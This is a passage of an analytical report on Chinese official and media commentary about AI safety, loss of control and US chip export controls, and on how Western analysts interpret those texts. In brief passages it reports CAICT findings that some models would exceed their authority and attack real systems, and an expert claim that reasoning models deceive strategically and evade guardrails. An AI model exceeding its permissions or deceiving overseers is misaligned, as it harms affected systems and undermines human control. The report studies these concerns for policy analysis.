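Hu Dingkun was also gentler than Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under People's Daily. Global Times attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Hu described Amodei's proposal neutrally and attributed to Ng the suggestion that large companies exploit fear to keep out competitors.

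The most practical article, *AI越界警示* (Hu Naying 呼娜英, 2026), appeared on 28 October in Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a newspaper run by Xinhua. Hu helps run the safety governance department of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank under the industry ministry. Hu argues that the incidents don't show that AI is generally out of control, let alone conscious. Some tests had switched off protections that ordinary users would have, and looking up public test material is much less harmful than breaking into a working system. However, CAICT found in its own tests that some leading models would exceed their authority and attack real systems under certain conditions.

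Hu Naying's recommendations are specific:

- Manage models according to their capabilities and potential harm, and report incidents.
- Test highly autonomous models independently before release, and again after major updates or new permissions.
- Require a person to confirm actions that involve money, important data or production equipment.

The article also admits that Chinese methods for evaluating high-risk autonomy and monitoring models after release need work. This is a researcher's opinion, but the researcher works close to a ministry that plays a large part in AI standards. The article is a much better source than Hu Dingkun's report for guessing what Chinese rules on agents might require next.

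Qiushi used the strongest language in November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in the journal itself, Qing Yuan wrote that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion" and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website reissued this passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (是说新语, 2026), so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

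Official alarm may have grown between July and November, but the authors differ in role as well as date, and Hu Naying's cautious article appeared less than three weeks before Qing Yuan's. Reuters mentions an earlier expert commentary on the CAC's website that linked loss of control to threats to human survival. Qing Yuan's essay added the claim, in a journal that outranks S&T Daily, that the signs were already visible. Its proposals are milder than its diagnosis. They include red lines and human control, but Qing Yuan recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and public health.

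### S&T Daily's own calls for supervision

A search found no commentator article in which S&T Daily itself calls for stricter safety supervision of AI. The closest match is the forum report of 18 July, *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙云、王春, 2026). MOST was the forum's guiding body, so the ministry was at least willing to sponsor discussion of AI safety.

The Chinese speakers were frank about technical weaknesses. Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University, said that external guardrails no longer worked, because a model that can reason and plan can find the gaps and deceive strategically. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) described three levels of safety, in which AI developers or systems dare not do harm, cannot do harm, or do not want to. Xiong said most work so far had gone into the first, which relies on laws and punishment.

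Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, warned of reckless decisions and of AI that serves only a few. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge suggested removing the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from training data and having cloud companies check the identities of people who want high-risk capabilities.

Long and Wang close with the shared judgement that innovation and safety must be balanced, which commits the paper to very little. But their report shows that S&T Daily was willing to print Chinese scientists' doubts about current safety methods. The absence of Chinese voices from Hu Dingkun's October report therefore looks more like the foreign-news column's usual practice than a ban on the subject.

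### US chip controls

The United States imposed broad controls on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. Searches found no S&T Daily article on the controls from any point up to November 2026, although the paper had run a well-known series on chokepoint technologies four years before they were imposed. The searches found only one item on chips at all. *自主研发！我国团队攻克国产芯片这一关键难题* (科技日报, 2026) reports in its headline that a Chinese team has independently solved a key problem in domestic chips. This fits the self-reliance theme in Xi's letter to the paper, but one headline can't show how S&T Daily connects that theme to American policy.

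If such an article does turn up, it can be compared with coverage in other Chinese outlets. In July the news site Guancha published *“特朗普以为中国还得买，等来的却是：谢谢，但不用了”* (柳白, 2026), which argued confidently that China no longer needs to buy US chips. Washington had relaxed its limits on some Nvidia chips, but the US commerce secretary told Congress in April that China had not bought any of the company's powerful H200 AI chips because it wanted to invest in its own industry. Guancha also cited a Chinese-built supercomputer that had just ranked first in the world.

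The American rule of 16 November 2026, which restricts the use of advanced chips over the internet from data centres outside China, complicated that story. Caixin's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) puts the threshold for a data centre or linked group at about the computing power of 750 H200s, far too little for models that need clusters of ten thousand chips. *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* (心智观察所, 2026), a commentary on the technology site Huxiu, reports a 90-day transition and admits that renting foreign chips had worked well for Chinese companies. So China could decline to buy H200s while its companies still depended on American chips abroad, which an article celebrating self-reliance would miss if it counted only chips sold in China.

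Chinese writers of every kind conclude that controls should speed up self-reliance, so we would learn almost nothing from finding the same argument in S&T Daily. Days before the rule, a Global Times commentary, *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* (2026), praised efforts to build both chips and the software to run on them. The day after the rule took effect on 19 November, a stockbroker's analyst made much the same argument and recommended domestic chip companies to investors, as Wang (王, 2026) reported in *国泰海通计算机首席分析师杨林：BIS强化先进算力远程访问管制，国产算力链有望受益*.

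Chinese commentary is more informative when it admits weaknesses. In June the Party journal Red Flag Manuscript published *在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势*, an essay by Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026). Yang wrote that China had not fundamentally escaped its dependence on others for high-end training chips, that foreign companies still led in the main software frameworks, and that Chinese researchers were too used to following other people's ideas. The Huxiu commentary adds that a domestic chip's peak speed matters less than whether thousands of the chips can work together and recover from faults. A staff report on a Chinese chip would be more useful if it addressed these problems.

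### Whether safety and self-reliance meet

Chip controls and AI safety do appear together in some official texts, though not in the three S&T Daily articles from 2026.

| Text | On losing control of AI | On US controls or the misuse of "national security" |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech, 17 July | Keep AI under human control | Opposes overstretching national security; does not name chips |
| S&T Daily commentator, 18 July | Only "safe and controllable" | Rejects zero-sum thinking |
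| S&T Daily forum report, 18 July | Experts describe technical dangers | Nothing |
| Zhong Yan, Qiushi website, 24 July | A real risk | Repeats Xi's objection |
| Meng Fanzhe, People's Daily, 6 August | Keep AI under human control | Nothing |
| Hu Dingkun, S&T Daily, 1 October | Quotes both sides | Nothing |
| Hu Naying, Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 28 October | Not proved in general, but act now | Nothing |
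| Qing Yuan, Qiushi, 16 November | Possible threat to human survival | Condemns unilateral export controls |

Qing Yuan makes the connection most clearly, arguing that repeated export controls have damaged trust between the major powers, making it harder for them to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. This is a diplomatic argument against the controls, and Qing Yuan doesn't claim that AI would be safer if it ran on Chinese chips. The shorter version on Qiushi's website kept the passage on human survival but left out the one on export controls.

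Meng comes closer to a safety argument for Chinese technology. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's engineers found that guardrails stopped several closed models from analysing the attack code, so they ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-source model, on their own machines. But Meng's point was about open models, and the article doesn't mention chips.

Commentary on AI safety and on chip controls uses the word 可控 ("controllable") in different senses. In 安全可控 it usually describes AI that people can keep within limits, while in 自主可控 it describes technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Yang uses 自主可控 for the computing systems China should build, and dismisses panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding. A keyword search for 可控 would count that essay as evidence of concern about controlling AI, though Yang was mostly worried about who controls the supply of chips.

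## How outside analysts read the paper and where their readings fail

The last step is to decide how much to infer from an article. Readers can learn from the methods and mistakes of three organisations that do similar work in English. DigiChina, the Stanford translation project, covers texts ranging from laws to officials' commentaries and company strategies. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, reports on China's response to AI risks in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. It states in the first issue, *AI Safety in China #1*, that it takes no money from governments or political groups. Georgetown's CSET translates and analyses Chinese documents.

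Of CSET, DigiChina and Concordia AI, only CSET is documented as having used S&T Daily. Searches found no DigiChina or Concordia AI text that cites the paper, though both have published a lot and may have used it somewhere. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech, five specialists discussed the speech and related government initiatives without citing S&T Daily.

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs Scout, a tool that summarises selected articles from about a dozen Chinese sources, including S&T Daily. According to ETO's *Documentation*, editors leave out articles that are vague or redundant, and summaries of foreign news that add nothing about China. Hu Dingkun's October 2026 report on OpenAI might well be left out for that last reason. Scout's users therefore see a more substantial S&T Daily than its Chinese readers do. ETO warns against using Scout to draw conclusions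 about China's overall priorities. CSET has also studied a series that the paper ran in 2018.

### The 2018 series on chokepoint technologies

On 16 April 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that relied heavily on American chips. Three days later S&T Daily began a series on technologies that China could not make well enough for itself, as The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements, says state-owned newspaper editor* (2018) recounts. The series ran until 3 July and had 35 articles, each on a different technology and starting on the front page.

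Liu Yadong, then the paper's editor-in-chief, made the argument behind the series publicly at a Beijing seminar on 21 June. He said that China's large gap with the West in science and technology should be common knowledge, and that people who hyped Chinese achievements had "fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves", in the translation in the South China Morning Post's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader in science*. According to China Policy, Liu used the series as evidence and started a fierce debate. These accounts don't establish whether the series was Liu's idea or the ministry's.

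Liu was blunt, but he wasn't necessarily defying anyone, because some candour about weaknesses suited official needs that summer. He argued that boasting helped foreigners who wanted to portray China as a threat. The China Project adds that the government had told Chinese media to play down Made in China 2025, its plan for industrial modernisation, and that the editor of the nationalist Global Times approved of Liu's remarks.

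Ben Murphy analysed the series in *Chokepoints*, a report that CSET published in May 2022. Official Chinese documents often complain that others control key technologies, but they rarely name the technologies or the "others". The newspaper named both. Murphy's *Appendix* lists the experts quoted on each technology, the foreign suppliers or their countries for all but one, and Chinese developers for about three quarters. It also assigns each technology to an area of application:

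| Area | Articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 11 | Microchips, the photolithography machines that print them, operating systems |
| Aerospace | 6 | Steel for landing gear, aircraft design software |
| Advanced manufacturing | 5 | Touch sensors and core algorithms for robots |
| Biology and medicine | 4 | Electron microscopes, parts for medical scanners |
| Vehicles | 4 | Laser sensors for self-driving cars, battery separators |
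| Infrastructure | 3 | Heavy gas turbines, bearings for tunnelling machines |
| Underwater equipment | 2 | Underwater connectors |

AI is not on the list, although several of the electronics entries matter to it.

Murphy concluded that the worst chokepoints were high-end electronic components and special steels, where one or a few companies in the United States or other democracies dominated the market. Chinese companies contributed to the dependence by buying foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. Breakthroughs at Chinese universities often failed to become products. The articles also described progress in replacing imports through China's own research, reverse engineering and purchases of foreign companies.

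The finding about Chinese buyers is the most convincing, because some of the evidence came from people with a reason to hide it. An employee of a Chinese manufacturer said that an oil company had told him it wouldn't dare use domestic underwater connectors. An engineer at a robotics company said some Chinese firms preferred second-hand foreign robots to new domestic ones.

Other sources had reasons to exaggerate. The vice president of a hydraulics company told the paper that China imported more than 90% of its high-pressure piston pumps, and that domestic makers needed government support. For its article on database software, the paper quoted an industry observer and a specialist at IBM, one of the foreign suppliers. The only expert in the article on microspheres, tiny particles used in screens and chips, was the chairman of a Chinese company that makes them. He said he had broken a Japanese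 monopoly.

The series is good evidence of what some Chinese engineers and managers considered serious weaknesses in 2018, and of what MOST's newspaper was willing to print. It doesn't show that the government had adopted the list or considered these 35 technologies the most important. Reporters chose the subjects, and a technology they left out could have been just as hard to replace. The prices and market shares it reports are more than eight years old.

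Murphy's appendix makes it easier to avoid some of these mistakes, because it separates statements by named experts from those in the reporter's own voice. However, it labels the reporter's statements "S&T Daily", which makes them look more authoritative than they are, since interns wrote two of the 35 articles on their own. The entry on laser sensors also contains an error: a passage about force sensors for robots appears where China's difficulties should be described. Anyone relying on an entry should check the original article, which the appendix links to.

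The report's subtitle calls the dependencies "China's Self-Identified", which is a little too strong, and some journalists went further. The Register announced a "semi-secret list" of the technologies that most worried Beijing, though the articles had been on a national newspaper's front page. The Wire China described the technologies as areas where "Beijing itself" thought China was behind, but warned that they were slightly dated. A later newsletter, The Asymmetric's *Checking China's chokeholds*, accurately credited the list to "state media".

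### Concordia AI's comparison of experts and officials

Concordia AI pays close attention to how much official authority a text has. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the organisation's research, arranged Chinese AI policy in layers, from binding regulations down to softer measures. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, usually puts its own interpretation under a separate heading, "Implications", so readers can tell summary from inference. When a plan came out at an earlier World AI Conference, the newsletter's *Special Edition* noted that the conference, not the central government, had issued it, and that it named no government body to carry it out.

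Brief no. 24, from December 2025, illustrates the method with its coverage of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts warned in a report for the conference's AI committee that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival". They proposed shared early warning and international emergency procedures, including a halt to the use of dangerous models. AI Safety in China said the report might influence the CAC because of the conference's close ties to the regulator.

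The newsletter then checked the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions, which barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. It concluded that experts, not top political leaders, were still driving the discussion of frontier risks (severe dangers from the most advanced models). Someone who read only the experts' report could easily have missed this.

The conclusion is sound if it is limited to top leaders. The summaries can't show that the CAC was uninterested, because two months earlier bodies under the CAC had released a safety framework that discussed loss of control. The position also changed quickly. The following July, Xi spoke publicly about losing control of AI, and in September 2026 a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged the same risk.

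The same brief shows that officials and their advisers can acknowledge a risk without prioritizing it. The think tank CAICT had called loss of control over highly advanced AI very severe, but rated it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

### Whether *anquan* now includes frontier risks

In 2024 Matt Sheehan argued that Chinese officials were beginning to share international concerns about catastrophic AI risks. He acknowledged that the word *anquan* complicated this argument, since it can also refer to cybersecurity or control of political content. His most important evidence was a July 2024 Party decision that called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*.

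Sheehan inferred the clause's meaning from its position. It appears in a subsection on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, while concerns about AI-generated content are in a different section. He concluded that the leadership had large-scale dangers to the public in mind. Later official commentaries were less clear. One described the risks in terms of jobs, privacy and international norms, but a People's Daily article called for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan accepted that this left the specific risks uncertain.

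Alex Colville of the China Media Project objected in July 2025 that Western researchers were imagining a convergence. His main example was a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. Scott Singer, a colleague of Sheehan's at Carnegie, had read it as a sign of a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on safeguards.

Colville compared the pledge with standards that the CAC released three months later. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to those standards, which cover 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values" come first. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. In a related set of sample questions, advocating human rights could count as a threat to state power.

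Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model recommended some, but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives.

This is strong evidence about what Chinese companies must test for before launching a chatbot, but weaker evidence against Sheehan, who had already separated the Party's clause from its concerns about content. And a company can test a model for both political answers and dangerous abilities. Colville is more persuasive about the pledge itself. The pledge and the standards both require red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers, and the regulator had its own definition of a bad answer. A Western reader of the pledge's English version would probably have imagined different tests.

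A search found no direct reply, but Sheehan and Singer (2025) returned to the question that October in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They examined the second version of the CAC-guided safety framework, which warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. They thought the framework's main audience was Chinese, partly because it was released at a domestic cybersecurity event and not at the United Nations a week later. They also conceded much of Colville's argument, acknowledging that the framework isn't binding and that control of political content had been the main motive for China's binding AI rules and would probably remain so.

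Xi's speech in July 2026 strengthened the case for convergence. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said it contained Xi's first known mention of AI-specific loss of control. But she was not sure that China's leaders worried about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful" change, but couldn't tell whether it was strategic or opportunistic.

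Qiushi's November essay on threats to human survival makes it hard to argue that official concern about *anquan* excludes frontier risks. But Colville's warning still applies to individual texts, especially the rules for launching a chatbot.

### Common errors and how to catch them

Analysts can easily mistake an expert's view for the state's when it sounds official. The headline of Bi and Long's (2025) S&T Daily interview, *AI for Good Needs Governance, Int'l Cooperation*, could come from a Chinese diplomat, but the interviewee was Salvatore Aricò, an Italian ocean scientist. With Chinese experts, it is harder to tell whether they are speaking for the state. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that they sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not yet decided.

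Analysts can check a reading by looking up the speaker's post, finding out whether policy was already settled, and considering what the speaker might gain. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research who has long warned about unreliable AI, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards. His warnings may be sincere, but they also help the company's business. Careful wording also helps, as in DigiChina's title *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, which describes what officials heard without implying that they agreed.

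Analysts can mistake a reprint for a new position. In September 2020, the Education Ministry's website posted excerpts from the chokepoint series that were more than two years old. Xi had warned scientists about China's reliance on imports that same month, so the excerpts could have passed for an official response. The entries on chips and photolithography also left out the experts' names, which made the experts' claims look like the ministry's own. CSET translated the excerpts as *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021).

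Analysts can identify a reprint by reading the source line and searching for a distinctive sentence to find the earliest version. Speeches need the same check. Xi's *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (2021) appeared in Qiushi almost three years after he gave the speech, and DigiChina's introduction sensibly treats its publication as a sign of continuity. Reposting an article doesn't necessarily give it more authority. A Chinese government website reposted Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025), but this alone doesn't make the article government policy.

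Even specialists can find translated terms hard to interpret. Brief no. 20 of AI Safety in China connected growing attention to AI safety with an essay on national security that called for technologies to be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Sheehan had found that when senior leaders used a very similar phrase in earlier years, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI. The essay supports both readings because it mentions growing technological risks and includes the accusation that advanced countries hold others back. The newsletter's "safe/secure" is a good translation because it keeps the ambiguity. The other items listed with the phrase are the best guide to its meaning. Epidemics and industrial accidents suggest safety, while foreign suppliers suggest control of technology.

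A single article or speech is not enough to show a trend. Chemistry World's *Policy change looks to move away from scientific hype* took Liu's 2018 speech as a sign that China was giving up extravagant publicity for its science. Some other evidence at the time supported this, including the instructions about Made in China 2025. But in January 2026 the science minister asked Science and Technology Daily to raise confidence in Chinese innovation, so any change was not permanent. Before describing a trend, an analyst should look for similar articles by other writers over at least several months, and for articles that point the other way.

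Omissions in official texts are easy to misread. In November 2025 a government white paper on arms control discussed the risk that AI could help people misuse chemicals, but its sections on biological and nuclear weapons did not mention AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China did not assume that officials were indifferent to those dangers. It usefully checked other official texts, where government bodies had raised them, and looked for an ordinary reason for the omission. China had just co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemicals that it probably wanted to publicise.

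The same checks help readers avoid mistaking a law's absence from a plan for a loss of official interest. China's 2025 legislative plan no longer mentioned an "AI Law", but the State Council's plan of May 2026 showed that officials were still interested. Zhang Linghan, who had helped write one of the competing drafts, had argued that officials' approach was evolving and had not stalled, as AI Safety in China reported in brief no. 21.
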